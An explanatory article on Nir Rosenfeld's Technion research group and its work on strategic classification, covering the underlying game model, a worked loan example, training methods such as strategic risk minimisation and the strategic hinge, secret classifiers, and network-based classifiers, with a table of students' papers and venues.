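# Nir Rosenfeld's research group at the Technion and its influence on machine learning with strategic users

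## The research group and the problem it studies

Strategic classification is the study of how to learn a yes-or-no decision rule when the people being judged can spend money or effort to change their data and get a yes. Banks that score loan applicants face this problem, as do universities and employers that filter applications by computer. Nir Rosenfeld, a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, runs a research group that has published on it since 2021. The group is best known for a way to train models by gradient methods (repeated small numerical adjustments) that accounts for how people will respond.

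*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the version of the problem that most later papers adopt, usually citing it by its publication date of 2016. Its opening example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. An admissions office might want to use this number, but parents who learn of it can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Keeping the rule secret is poor protection, since rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that everyone knows the rule, and look for rules that still work when people try to game them.

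Their model is a game with two moves. First the system publishes a classifier $h$, which takes a person's features $x$ (the measured facts about that person) and returns +1 for yes or −1 for no. Each person then decides whether to change $x$ into some other $x'$. A cost function $c(x, x')$ gives the price of the change, and the person picks whatever leaves them best off:

$$\Delta_h(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \; h(x') - c(x, x')$$

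This $\Delta_h$, called the response mapping or best response, gives the features a person will present once they know the classifier. Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so a person who would be classified −1 changes their features only if they can get a +1 at a cost of less than 2. The system's payoff is its strategic accuracy, the share of people it classifies correctly after they have responded. A classification is correct if it matches the truth about the person before the change, since owning unread books does not make someone a better student.

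### A loan example

Suppose a bank uses one feature, a credit score, and applicants who start at 700 or above repay while everyone else defaults. Strategy-blind training, or ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM), assumes people will not change their features, so it puts the cut-off at 700. Now suppose each point an applicant adds to their score reduces their utility by 0.02.

An applicant with a score of 650 needs 50 more points to reach the cutoff of 700. Gaining them costs 1, and approval is worth 2 more than rejection, so the applicant raises the score. An applicant at 590 would need 110 points, at a cost of 2.2, and doesn't try. The cost equals the benefit at 100 points, so the effective cutoff is 600, and the bank lends to everyone who started between 600 and 700, all of whom default.

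If the bank anticipates this, it can publish a cut-off of 800. Only applicants who start above 700 then find the climb worthwhile, which restores the intended bar. But the higher cut-off harms some deserving applicants. An applicant at 750, who could get the loan at no cost under the old rule, must now bear a cost of 1. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, measure this harm using the "social burden", which Milli and colleagues proposed in 2019 and which is the average cost that deserving people must bear to be accepted. If the deserving applicants have scores spread evenly from 700 to 900, the higher cut-off raises the burden from zero to 0.5 each.

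The bank's first mistake was a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The cause is usually outside the model. Here, the model itself causes the shift through the incentives it creates, as Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) stress in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*.

Performative prediction is the general study of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The field's central device is the distribution map, a function that assigns to every possible model the data that would result from deploying it. The map does not specify why the data change. Strategic classification is a much more specific problem, in which the data change because people respond to the model out of self-interest.

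The wider theory also explains why retraining alone does not solve the bank's problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest error of any model after deployment. The two can differ in the loan example. Suppose applicants are spread evenly across all scores. With the cut-off at 700, the next batch of data contains a cluster of applicants at exactly 700, nearly all of them defaulters, so the bank raises the cut-off a little. It keeps raising it until slightly past 750. At 760, for instance, the cluster comes from people who started between 660 and 760, and most of them repay. No other cut-off looks better on the data the bank now has, so retraining stops, with the bank still lending to people who started between 660 and 700. A cut-off of 800 would make no errors, but to find it the bank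 has to reason about responses it has not yet observed.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible strategic accuracy when the cost function is "separable", meaning that it has the form $\max\{0,\, c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}$. The cost in the loan example has this form, with $c_2(x')$ equal to 0.02 times the new score and $c_1(x)$ equal to 0.02 times the old one. For general cost functions, they proved that even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can find one unless P equals NP. They also tested their algorithm on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was somewhat wrong.

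Five years later, Levanon and Rosenfeld observed that hardly anyone was using such algorithms. The work was mostly theoretical and relied on strong assumptions, such as that the system is given the exact cost function. They put the response mapping inside the training procedure to address this, and much of the group's later work builds on this approach.

### The people

Nir Rosenfeld earned a first degree in computer science and psychology at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and stayed for a doctorate in computer science under Amir Globerson. He then did postdoctoral work at Harvard with David Parkes and Yaron Singer. He is now an assistant professor at the Technion and, according to the biography for his talk *Strategic Classification: Learning With Data That 'Behaves'*, heads its Behavioral Machine Learning lab. The research interests on his homepage include predicting human behaviour,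 machine learning that aims to improve people's welfare, strategic classification and performative prediction, and tools that support human decisions.

The Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* catalogue lists three master's theses supervised by Rosenfeld. Sagi Levanon's (2022) is about generalised strategic classification and aligned incentives, which are also the subject of a second paper with Rosenfeld. Itay Eilat's (2023) is about people whose responses depend on one another. Eilat's papers from those years are *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks* and *Performative Recommendation*. Guy Horowitz's (2023) shares its main title with the paper *Causal Strategic Classification* and is about changes to features that also change the true outcome.

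The catalogue is out of date. Technion notices of thesis seminars list Rosenfeld as adviser to four more master's students: Yonatan Sommer for *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025), Maayan Ehrenberg for *Adversaries With Incentives* (2025), Ohad Einav for *A market for accuracy* (2025) and Bana Sadi for *Accuracy as a limited resource* (2026). Eden Saig wrote a doctorate under Rosenfeld and then moved to the California Institute of Technology, according to the Technion's *Warm Congratulations to Dr. Eden Saig* (2026).

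Elan Rosenfeld was at Carnegie Mellon University, not a Technion student, when he and Nir Rosenfeld wrote *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023). The paper studies how to train a system without knowing what it costs people to make changes.

### The papers of 2024 to 2026

In his February 2025 Technion seminar *Strategic Classification*, Nir Rosenfeld argued that the basic problem is a framework to which one can add more elaborate economics. Most of the group's recent papers do this by letting something that Hardt and colleagues held fixed depend on the classifier.

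*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people decide whether to apply at all. In its model, a firm screens candidates with a classifier, and those who pass take a costly trial that reveals whether they are qualified. Candidates don't know in advance whether they will pass the screen, but they know their group's published precision, which is the share of its members passing the screen who turn out to be qualified. If getting hired is worth 1 and the trial costs 0.6, members of a group with precision 0.7 apply, while members of a group with precision 0.5 stay away, even if some of them are qualified. The firm influences these figures through its choice of classifier, and Horowitz and colleagues prove that under mild conditions it can determine which groups apply. They propose a constraint, related to ones in fairness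 research, that makes groups start to apply in an order that depends only on how many of their members are qualified. Their experiments use real data but simulate the applicants' behavior, so they test the training method but not whether real candidates reason this way.

The loan example also assumed a cost of 0.02 per point without explaining where it came from. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that create the prices themselves, as university admissions rules have created a market in test preparation. It shows that with one seller per feature and a linear classifier, prices settle in proportion to the classifier's weights, so doubling the relative weight of test scores doubles the relative price of a point. Raising the approval threshold then does less than the bank would hope, because prices adjust to counter it. A classifier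 stays accurate in the market it creates only if the people it ought to accept are also the ones with money, so training tends to favour richer applicants. These results depend heavily on the assumption that sellers coordinate to keep prices up. Sellers have no production costs in the model, so ordinary price competition would drive prices towards zero.

In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) move from a single system to competing ones and study how a firm should train its model when rivals offer predictions to the same people. Each person picks at random among the firms that predict correctly for them. With two firms, a firm's market share is half the sum of its accuracy and the fraction of people for whom it alone is right. A firm can therefore gain market share by giving up accuracy, and its customers can benefit too. Suppose both firms use the same classifier, which is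 80% accurate, so each gets 40% of the market. If one switches to a classifier that is 76% accurate but is the only one correct for 12% of people, its share rises to 44% and its rival's to 48%. The fraction of people with at least one accurate provider rises from 80% to 92%.

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) ask which groups of users remain after a system has run for a long time, assuming that groups with better predictions grow and the others shrink. If the system trains its model only once, the group with the highest initial accuracy eventually takes over. Measured accuracy rises throughout because the users the model served badly leave, even though the model itself has not improved. Retraining does not prevent the other groups from disappearing if every new model is the best possible one. But when training is imperfect, because data is limited or because practitioners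 use approximate error measures, a mixed population can become stable.

Both papers start from the idea that accuracy is scarce, so some people will have to go without correct predictions. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) ask what it would mean to train for social benefit. They point out that maximising accuracy already involves a value judgement, because it treats a correct prediction as worth the same to everyone. In *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) ask how a system could learn what correct predictions are worth to people who have an incentive to exaggerate. They hold an auction among the people in the training data. Each bid becomes that person's weight in training, and anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the smallest bid that would still have secured it. A higher bid can never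 make a person's own prediction worse, so, by a classic result in auction theory, honest bidding is everyone's best strategy.

Sadi and colleagues prove that for common linear methods, such as logistic regression, the number of people who end up paying stays below a constant however large the sample. But for nearest-neighbour methods, which judge a person by the most similar people in the data, that number grows at least in proportion to the sample when labels are noisy.

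In a paper on security, Ehrenberg, Roy Ganz and Rosenfeld apply the same economic outlook. Standard defences train a model against an opponent who wants to do it as much harm as possible. The three researchers ask whether a model can do better by preparing for opponents who have aims of their own. The possible gain depends on how far the defender can narrow down their possible aims.

Hikri and Rosenfeld study how much of its decision rule a system should reveal when a regulator requires some disclosure. The system announces a set of possible classifiers, and cautious applicants change their features only if the change would satisfy every one of them. In the loan example this achieves little, because a bank that announces a threshold "somewhere between 700 and 800" gets the same behaviour as one that announces 800, with the same burden on deserving applicants. Announcing a set can help more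 when there are several features, because linear classifiers can together deter people in a pattern that no single one could produce. Accuracy can then exceed what the best linear classifier would reach if nobody responded.

Two other 2026 papers have mostly authors from outside the group. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Günlük and colleagues, 2026), whose first authors are at Mila and the Université de Montréal, studies the role of causal features when people adapt. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) examines when a class of rules that is learnable from examples stays learnable once people respond. Such a class can become unlearnable even with a single feature and a fixed limit on how far anyone can move.

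Two other strands come from master's thesis seminars. Benyamin Trachtenberg's *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) extends the theory beyond linear rules. Aviad Philipp's *Behavioral Strategic Classification* (2026) questions the assumption, made in nearly all of this work, that applicants are rational. Philipp draws on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. High reference points, Philipp shows, can make a classifier more accurate because people put in more effort, but this leaves them worse off.

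The table gives the main papers with their venues; ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS are leading machine-learning conferences.

| Person | Tie to the group | Work with Nir Rosenfeld | Venue and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagi Levanon | Master's student | *Strategic Classification Made Practical* | ICML 2021 |
| | | *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* | ICML 2022 |
| Itay Eilat | Master's student | *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks* | ICLR 2023 |
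| | | *Performative Recommendation* | ICML 2023 |
| Guy Horowitz | Master's student | *Causal Strategic Classification* | ICML 2023 |
| | | *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* | ICML 2024 |
| Elan Rosenfeld | Coauthor, Carnegie Mellon | *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* | ICML 2024 |
| Maayan Ehrenberg | Master's student | *Adversaries With Incentives* | ICLR 2025 |
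| Yonatan Sommer | Master's student | *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* | ICML 2025 |
| Ohad Einav | Master's student | *A Market for Accuracy* | ICML 2025 |
| Eden Saig | Doctoral student | *Evolutionary Prediction Games* | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Benyamin Trachtenberg | Master's student | *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Haifeng Xu | Coauthor | *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* | Preprint, 2025 |
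| Ivri Hikri | Coauthor, Technion | *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* | ICML 2026 |
| Bana Sadi | Master's student | *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* | ICML 2026 |
| Aviad Philipp | Master's student | *Behavioral Strategic Classification* | Thesis seminar, 2026 |

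## Sagi Levanon: training a model through people's responses

Sagi Levanon and Nir Rosenfeld wrote *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) in response to a field that was still mostly theory. They complain that researchers built each algorithm for one narrow setting, as Hardt and colleagues did for separable costs, and that nobody knew how well the algorithms worked when their assumptions failed. The algorithms also lacked the flexibility of modern machine learning, where an engineer can add a layer to a network or change the loss (the formula that scores mistakes during training) and keep the rest as it is.

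Their alternative starts from an objective called strategic empirical risk minimisation (SERM). The training data describe people who have not yet reacted to the new classifier. For each of them, SERM works out what features the person would present to the classifier as it currently stands, and measures the error on those features:

$$\min_{f} \; \lambda R(f) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(y_i,\, f(\Delta_f(x_i))\big)$$

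Here $f$ is a score, and people with a positive score are classified as positive. $L$ is the loss, $y_i$ is the true label of person $i$, and $R$ is an optional penalty with weight $\lambda$. SERM uses the response $\Delta_f(x_i)$ where strategy-blind training uses $x_i$. This makes SERM difficult because $f$ determines both where people move and how they are classified once they get there.

Others had arrived at much the same objective. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, define it under the same name for a more general setting, in which some people would rather be rejected. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, call their version "incentive-aware ERM" and show with a small example why something like it is necessary. Half the population starts at point A and should be rejected, while the other half starts at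 B and should be accepted. People at A can pass themselves off as B, and people at B can pass themselves off as C. Training that ignores this behavior accepts B and rejects A, so everyone at A presents as B and the classifier is wrong half the time. A classifier that accepts only C makes no mistakes, because people at B can present as C and people at A cannot.

Both papers are mainly about how many examples learning requires, but Sundaram and colleagues also prove that SERM with linear classifiers is NP-hard when people's preferences differ arbitrarily, even if a perfect classifier exists. If everyone wants a yes equally and a given change takes everyone the same effort, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect linear classifier if one exists. But real data rarely allow a perfect classifier, and without one, minimising mistakes is NP-hard even when strategic behaviour is ignored. Practitioners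 usually get round this by choosing a smooth loss and using gradients to improve the classifier step by step. Levanon and Rosenfeld set out to do the same for SERM.

### The strategic response layer

A gradient measures how much the loss would change if each of the classifier's parameters changed slightly. The response mapping makes this measurement useless. In the loan example, an applicant with a score of 650 raises it exactly to the cut-off if the cut-off is below 750, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Moving the cut-off from 700 to 701 therefore doesn't change the decision, which flips only when the cut-off reaches 750. The gradient of the decision is zero on both sides of that point and undefined at it, so training that follows gradients won't start moving the cut-off towards 750.

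Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the response mapping with a smooth stand-in, which they build in three steps. The first is to replace the abrupt change from −1 to +1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$\sigma^*_\tau(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(z/\tau+1)^2+1} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(z/\tau-1)^2+1}$$

where $z$ is the person's score and $\tau$ sets how gradual the curve is. A score of zero gives 0, a score of $\tau$ gives about 0.62, and a score of $5\tau$ gives about 0.98. As $\tau$ shrinks, the curve approaches the original jump.

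A simulated person now looks for the features $x'$ that maximise $\sigma^*_\tau(w^\top x' + b) - c(x, x')$, where $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $b$ is a constant. This function can have several peaks, which makes it awkward to maximise. But the first term of the sigmoid above is convex (it curves upwards) and the second is concave (it curves downwards). If the cost is convex, subtracting it adds another concave term. The second step, the convex-concave procedure, replaces the convex term with a straight line that touches it at the person's current position. The resulting function is concave, so a standard solver can find its maximum. The procedure moves the person there, draws a new line and repeats. Most runs settled within five rounds. The method guarantees only a local maximum, so it can miss a better move further away.

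Training also requires the gradient of the answer, which measures how far the chosen $x'$ would shift if the classifier's weights changed a little. For this third step the paper uses a tool from *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019), a network layer that outputs the solution of an optimisation problem instead of computing its output from a formula. Its gradient is easiest to understand with one feature, where the solution is at the top of a smooth peak and the slope is zero. A small change in the weights makes the slope at that point slightly positive or negative, and the peak shifts to where the slope is zero again. The size of the shift is the change in slope divided by the curvature. This calculation uses only the solution, not the steps taken to find it, so it works with any solver.

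During training, the resulting strategic response layer takes in people's true features and outputs the features they would present, which the classifier then scores. The gradient of the loss passes back through the layer to the classifier's weights, so it accounts for how changing the weights would affect people's behaviour as well as the decisions.

This construction works only if the score is linear in the features people can change, because otherwise the sigmoid no longer splits neatly into a convex and a concave part. The score can depend on everything else in any way. For example, a lender could feed an applicant's fixed history through a neural network and add the result to a weighted sum of the features the applicant can still change. The method can also handle a network that transforms all the features first, but only by assuming that people change the transformed features directly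 and measuring the costs there. This makes sense only if the transformed features correspond to things people can change. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, criticise the linearity restriction and offer a way around it.

### What the 2021 experiments found

The first test uses the same review-spam data as Hardt and colleagues, with 7,076 examples split evenly between spammers and genuine users. A model trained without accounting for people's responses is 81% accurate if nobody responds to it. When people do respond, its accuracy falls to about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hardt's algorithm gets about 69% at best, and SERM gets about 80%.

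Much of SERM's advantage over Hardt's algorithm here comes from being able to use the right cost. Hardt's algorithm requires a separable cost, and the linear one it uses here assigns zero cost to movement in some directions. Under such a cost almost anyone could get accepted at no cost, so the test mixes in a quadratic cost, which applies to movement in every direction. Hardt's algorithm reaches 69% only when the quadratic share is close to zero, and drops to 50% as the share grows. SERM trains on the same mixed cost that the test uses, and reaches 80% when the quadratic share is at least 0.2. Its ability to accept any convex cost is a real benefit, but only to a user who knows the cost.

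A second test uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, to predict which companies will go bankrupt. Companies can alter only their latest figures, so the score stays linear in what they can change. SERM is roughly 15 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without accounting for these changes. With at least two periods of data, it nearly matches the accuracy that the other network would have if no company altered its figures. The dataset has only 422 companies, and each test used about 84 of them.

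Three more experiments, on artificial data with two features, relax the assumption that the system knows exactly how people can move:

- **The cost is unknown.** The system's estimate implies that people will move at most one unit, when in fact they will move up to two. A model that trusts the estimate gets 74%. Levanon and Rosenfeld instead minimise the worst loss over a range of costs around the estimate, and reach 91%. The range they chose does contain the true cost.
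- **The system can influence the cost.** A bank that issues credit cards, for instance, has some control over how hard it is to change the number of cards one holds. Choosing the cost and the classifier together raises accuracy from 72% to 97%.
- **People can move only along a curve.** A strategic model that assumes free movement gets 52%, far below the 89% of a strategy-blind model. SERM reaches 98% after first learning the approximate shape of the curve.

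The last result shows that anticipating the wrong responses can do more harm than ignoring responses altogether. This matters for interpreting the other results, because Levanon and Rosenfeld simulated every response. They used the same formula in training and testing, with a sharper sigmoid for the test ($\tau = 0.2$ instead of 1). The experiments show that the training method works if people respond according to the formula, but they don't test whether people do.

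### Penalties for harm to users

SERM on its own optimizes only for accuracy, so it can burden deserving people, as the higher cut-off did in the loan example. In bad cases the burden nearly equals the benefit of approval. Suppose one group starts just above zero on a single feature and deserves approval, while another starts just below zero and does not. Each unit of movement adds a burden of 1. A cut-off at 2 classifies everyone correctly, but the deserving group bears a burden of nearly 2 for an approval worth 2.

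Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore use the term $R$ in the objective to penalise harm to users, and they offer three versions of the penalty. The first is the negative of users' total utility, which is the value of the decisions they receive minus the cost of changing their features. The second is the social burden. The third is based on recourse, the ability of a rejected person to reverse the decision at a reasonable cost, and this penalty grows with the number of people whom the classifier rejects both before and after they respond. The layer already computes those responses, so the penalties fit into the same training procedure.

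On credit-card data, putting a small weight on any of the three penalties improved the outcome for users considerably, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is possible because classifiers with about the same accuracy can treat people very differently. Larger weights reduce accuracy. Unlike the social burden penalty, which counts only people who would repay, the utility and recourse penalties also count people who would default, so a lender that weights them heavily will approve some bad loans.

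### The strategic hinge

A year later, in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) found a problem with simply putting people's responses into a standard loss. They look at the hinge loss, $\max\{0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top x\}$, a common choice for linear classifiers, and leave out the constant $b$ for simplicity. The hinge penalises people who are on the wrong side of the boundary (where the score is zero) and people who are on the right side but too close to it. It therefore favours classifiers with a wide margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest example, and these tend to do well on new data.

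This stops working when people respond strategically. Nobody moves further than they need to, so everyone who moves stops exactly on the boundary. If even one person moves, the margin is zero, so it can't be used to choose between the many classifiers that may separate the moved data correctly. The hinge loss also becomes flat, because everyone who moves gets a score of zero and a loss of 1, however far away they started.

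This objection applies in part to the 2021 method, which also feeds moved features into a standard loss. The smooth response reduces the problem because simulated people no longer stop exactly on the boundary.

The remedy is to measure margins from where people start. Suppose the cost of a move is its straight-line distance. A yes is worth 2 more than a no, so people will move up to 2 units. Moving one unit straight towards the boundary raises the score by $\|w\|$, the length of the weight vector, so a person can gain at most $2\|w\|$ points. They will therefore end up with a yes if their original score plus $2\|w\|$ is positive. Putting this adjusted score into the hinge gives the strategic hinge:

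$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y\,(w^\top x + 2\|w\|)\}$$

Hikri and Rosenfeld describe the extra term as a "reward" added to everyone's score. The formula no longer contains the response mapping, so training needs neither a solver nor a special layer.

For example, a person might have a true label of −1 and a score of −1.5 under a classifier with $\|w\| = 1$. The ordinary hinge on the unmoved data is $\max\{0,\, 1 - 1.5\} = 0$, so training that ignores strategic behavior incurs no loss, even though the person will move 1.5 units and get a yes. The hinge on the moved data is 1, which reflects the mistake but would be the same for anyone else who moved. The strategic hinge is $1 + (-1.5 + 2) = 1.5$. If the person's score were −3, the boundary would be too far away to be worth reaching, so they would not move and the strategic hinge would be 0. The table adds two more starting points for a person with label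 −1.

| Original score | Does the person move? | Hinge, unmoved data | Hinge, moved data | Strategic hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| −1.5 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −2.5 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge loss on moved data takes only two values here and jumps between them at −2. The strategic hinge falls steadily as the person starts further from the boundary, so its gradient always gives training a useful direction. At −2.5 it still imposes a small penalty, because the person is only just far enough away to be deterred from moving.

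Levanon and Rosenfeld compared the losses on artificial data, using 50 training examples and averaging the results over 30 random splits. In three easy settings, the strategic hinge and the hinge on moved data both reached nearly the best possible accuracy with the full training set, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples. In a harder setting, the hinge on moved data never reached the optimum. It did poorly even on its own training examples, which suggests poor optimisation rather than too little data. The paper also gives a bound on the error to expect on new data, though the proof contained a mistake that *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* later corrected.

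### When people want correct predictions

The 2022 paper's larger aim is to drop the assumption that everybody wants a yes. In generalised strategic classification, each person also has some private information $z$ and acts on the benefit they believe they will get:

$$\Delta_h(x, z) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \tilde{u}_h(x', z) - c(x, x')$$

where $\tilde{u}_h$ is the perceived benefit. The usual problem is the special case in which people have no extra information and want a yes. Other choices describe opponents who want the classifier to be wrong, or people who have only a rough idea of what the classifier is. If $z$ is simply the answer a person wants, +1 or −1, and the cost is again straight-line distance, the strategic hinge needs only a small change: $2\|w\|$ becomes $2z\|w\|$. Levanon and Rosenfeld assume that the system can collect $z$ for the people in its training data, though not for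 the people it will later judge.

They are most interested in the case where people want the prediction to be correct, as users of a recommender or a search engine do. They call incentives aligned if some classifier does at least as well on people who respond as the best classifier does on people who don't.

In the simplest version, each person guesses their own true label and changes their features to get the matching prediction. Suppose 30% of people are close enough to the boundary to change their result, and 10% of guesses are wrong, regardless of where people start. Those close enough get whatever they guessed, which produces errors for 3% of the population. If the classifier is also wrong about another 5% of the population, who are too far from the boundary to correct it, the total error is 8%. Incentives are aligned if no classifier could get below 8% without people's responses. Users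 also gain, because their own guesses would be wrong 10% of the time. Whoever runs the system then has good reason to explain the model clearly, because people's adjustments make it more accurate.

To test this in a more realistic setting, Levanon and Rosenfeld used a dataset in which 290 users had each rated 40 of 300 coats. The system predicts whether a user will like a coat, but the user can first edit their profile so that the predictions better match their opinions of coats they already know. They compared the strategic hinge with the ordinary hinge while varying the number of known coats. The strategic hinge was clearly better with as few as four. The improvement was 5.7% with 12 coats and peaked at 6.4% with 24.

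The ratings are real, but the profile edits are again simulated. The 6.4% gain is for simulated users who choose their edits by minimising squared error, exactly as the system assumes. For simulated users who followed one of two other rules, the gain levelled off at 3.8% after 12 coats. The method therefore tolerates some error in its assumption about how people respond, at least when they are still solving a similar optimisation problem. Real shoppers editing a profile by hand might depart much further from the assumed rule.

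## Itay Eilat and Guy Horowitz: networks, content creators and real change

Levanon's methods mostly assume that people know the classifier, respond to it independently, and change only how they appear to it. Itay Eilat and Guy Horowitz, two more of Nir Rosenfeld's students, studied what happens when these assumptions fail.

### Guessing a hidden classifier

Many lenders keep their scoring rules secret, and applicants try to work them out from other people's results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, with Eilat among the coauthors, study a system that trains a strategic classifier $f$ as if everyone will see it, and then hides it. Each applicant sees the features and decisions of $m$ other people, learns an estimate $\hat f$ from them, and responds to that estimate. The "price of opacity" is the extra error this causes:

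$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

The first argument is the classifier the system uses, and the second is the one people respond to.

The loan example shows that a nearly correct estimate can do considerable harm. Suppose the bank's cut-off is 800 and applicants can afford to add up to 100 points. If they believe the cut-off is 795, those who start between 700 and 795 raise their scores only to 795, while those between 795 and 800 see no need to raise theirs. The bank then rejects everyone who started between 700 and 800, all of whom would have repaid. Overestimating the cut-off harms the bank far less. If applicants believe it is 805, only those between 700 and 705 give up, though some of the others raise their scores more than they need to.

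Ghalme and colleagues use the name "enlargement set" for the people whose result depends on whether they respond to $f$ or to $\hat f$. All of them would get a yes if they knew the rule, and get a no because they don't. If many of them don't deserve a yes, secrecy can even make the system more accurate, and the price of opacity is negative. But secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the public classifier would have made. It is therefore certain to hurt the system if

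$$\Pr(x \in E) > 2\,\text{err}(f, f)$$

where $E$ is the enlargement set. For example, if the public classifier would be wrong about 5% of people and the enlargement set holds 15%, secrecy corrects at most 5 points of error and creates at least 10.

To measure the harm from keeping the rule secret, Ghalme and colleagues tested Hardt and colleagues' algorithm on 20,222 loan requests from the peer-to-peer lender Prosper. The algorithm had to predict Prosper's own risk grade from six features, such as available credit. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and by about 4 points even when each saw 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public rule would have approved. Applicants could compensate by deliberately overshooting, but closing the gap required about 1,000 examples and an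 overshoot equal to a tenth of their budget.

Secrecy therefore harmed people with few contacts the most. In a simulation on Prosper's social network, one applicant would have got a loan with her true features. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, and she lost the loan because she changed her features based on their results.

These results are a good reason not to hide a classifier designed for public use. They don't show that a public classifier is better than every secret one, because the comparison keeps $f$ fixed. A system that could predict people's guesses could train a classifier for those guesses, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that the usual learning guarantees would still hold. They consider this less realistic, since a system that hides its rule usually can't tell what people will guess.

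### When one person's move helps another

Some lenders judge applicants partly by the people they know. Lenddo, a credit-scoring company that works in developing countries, does this for applicants without financial records. Eilat, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks*, study classifiers of this kind. A graph neural network combines each person's features with those of the people they are linked to. In the linear version used here, person $i$ is represented by

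$$\phi_i = \tilde w_{ii}\, x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \tilde w_{ji}\, x_j$$

and gets a yes if the score $\theta^\top \phi_i + b$ is positive. The weights $\tilde w$ come from the network and are never negative, while training chooses $\theta$ and $b$.

A person's best response now depends on what others do, so Eilat and colleagues let people respond in rounds. In each round, everyone looks at where the others stood after the previous round, and moves if moving would get them a yes and be worthwhile. Nobody moves more than once, because those who move stop on the boundary and later moves by others can only raise their score. The process therefore ends after at most as many rounds as there are people.

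Some people get a positive classification without changing their own features. In one of the paper's examples, a person has a feature value of −2.1 and a friend has −0.5. The person's score is 0.4 times their own value plus 0.6 times the friend's, or −1.14. Moving the maximum distance of 2 would raise the score only to −0.34, which is still negative, so the person does not move. But the friend finds it worthwhile to move from −0.5 to 1.5, which raises the person's score to 0.06. Eilat and colleagues call such people "hitchhikers".

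One person's move can also lead to a long chain of others. Eilat and colleagues construct a network in which using the links raises a classifier's accuracy from 66% to 100% if nobody responds to it, but the same classifier gets every case wrong once people respond.

Training has to anticipate these chains. Levanon's response layer needed a solver, but here the cost is straight-line distance and the shortest move to the boundary has a formula:

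$$x_i' = x_i - \frac{\theta^\top \phi_i + b}{\|\theta\|^2\, \tilde w_{ii}}\,\theta$$

The division by $\tilde w_{ii}$ reflects that people control only part of their own score, so the less weight the score gives their own features, the further they have to move. A sigmoid then replaces the abrupt choice between moving and staying. Simulated people go almost all the way if the move is well within their limit, halfway if it is exactly at the limit, and hardly anywhere if it is far beyond it. Each such layer represents one round, a stack of layers represents several, and gradients pass back through the whole stack.

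The tests used three standard networks of scientific papers linked by citations. The papers stood in for people, and groups of topics stood in for the yes and no labels. Training used three layers, although the simulated responses took between 7 and 11 rounds to settle. The last column gives the accuracy of rejecting every paper, calculated from the share of positive cases in each test set.

| Network | Strategy-blind training | Training with response layers | Strategy-blind, nobody responds | Reject everything |
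|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52.6% | 77.5% | 88.0% | about 64% |
| CiteSeer | 61.1% | 75.2% | 77.1% | about 51% |
| PubMed | 19.0% | 82.4% | 91.3% | about 82% |

The large gain on PubMed is weak evidence for the method. Only 18% of the test papers are positive, so accepting every paper would score about the same as strategy-blind training, and rejecting every paper would score about the same as training with response layers. The results on Cora and CiteSeer are better evidence, because on both the method clearly beats strategy-blind training and also beats accepting or rejecting every paper.

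A separate experiment on artificial data varied how much the classifier relied on links. Accuracy was highest with about 70% of the weight on other people's features, as long as nobody responded to the classifier. Once people did respond, training that ignored strategic behavior performed worst at about that same weight. A designer who tunes a network model on old data could therefore choose the setting that is easiest to exploit.

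### Rewarding creators for being different

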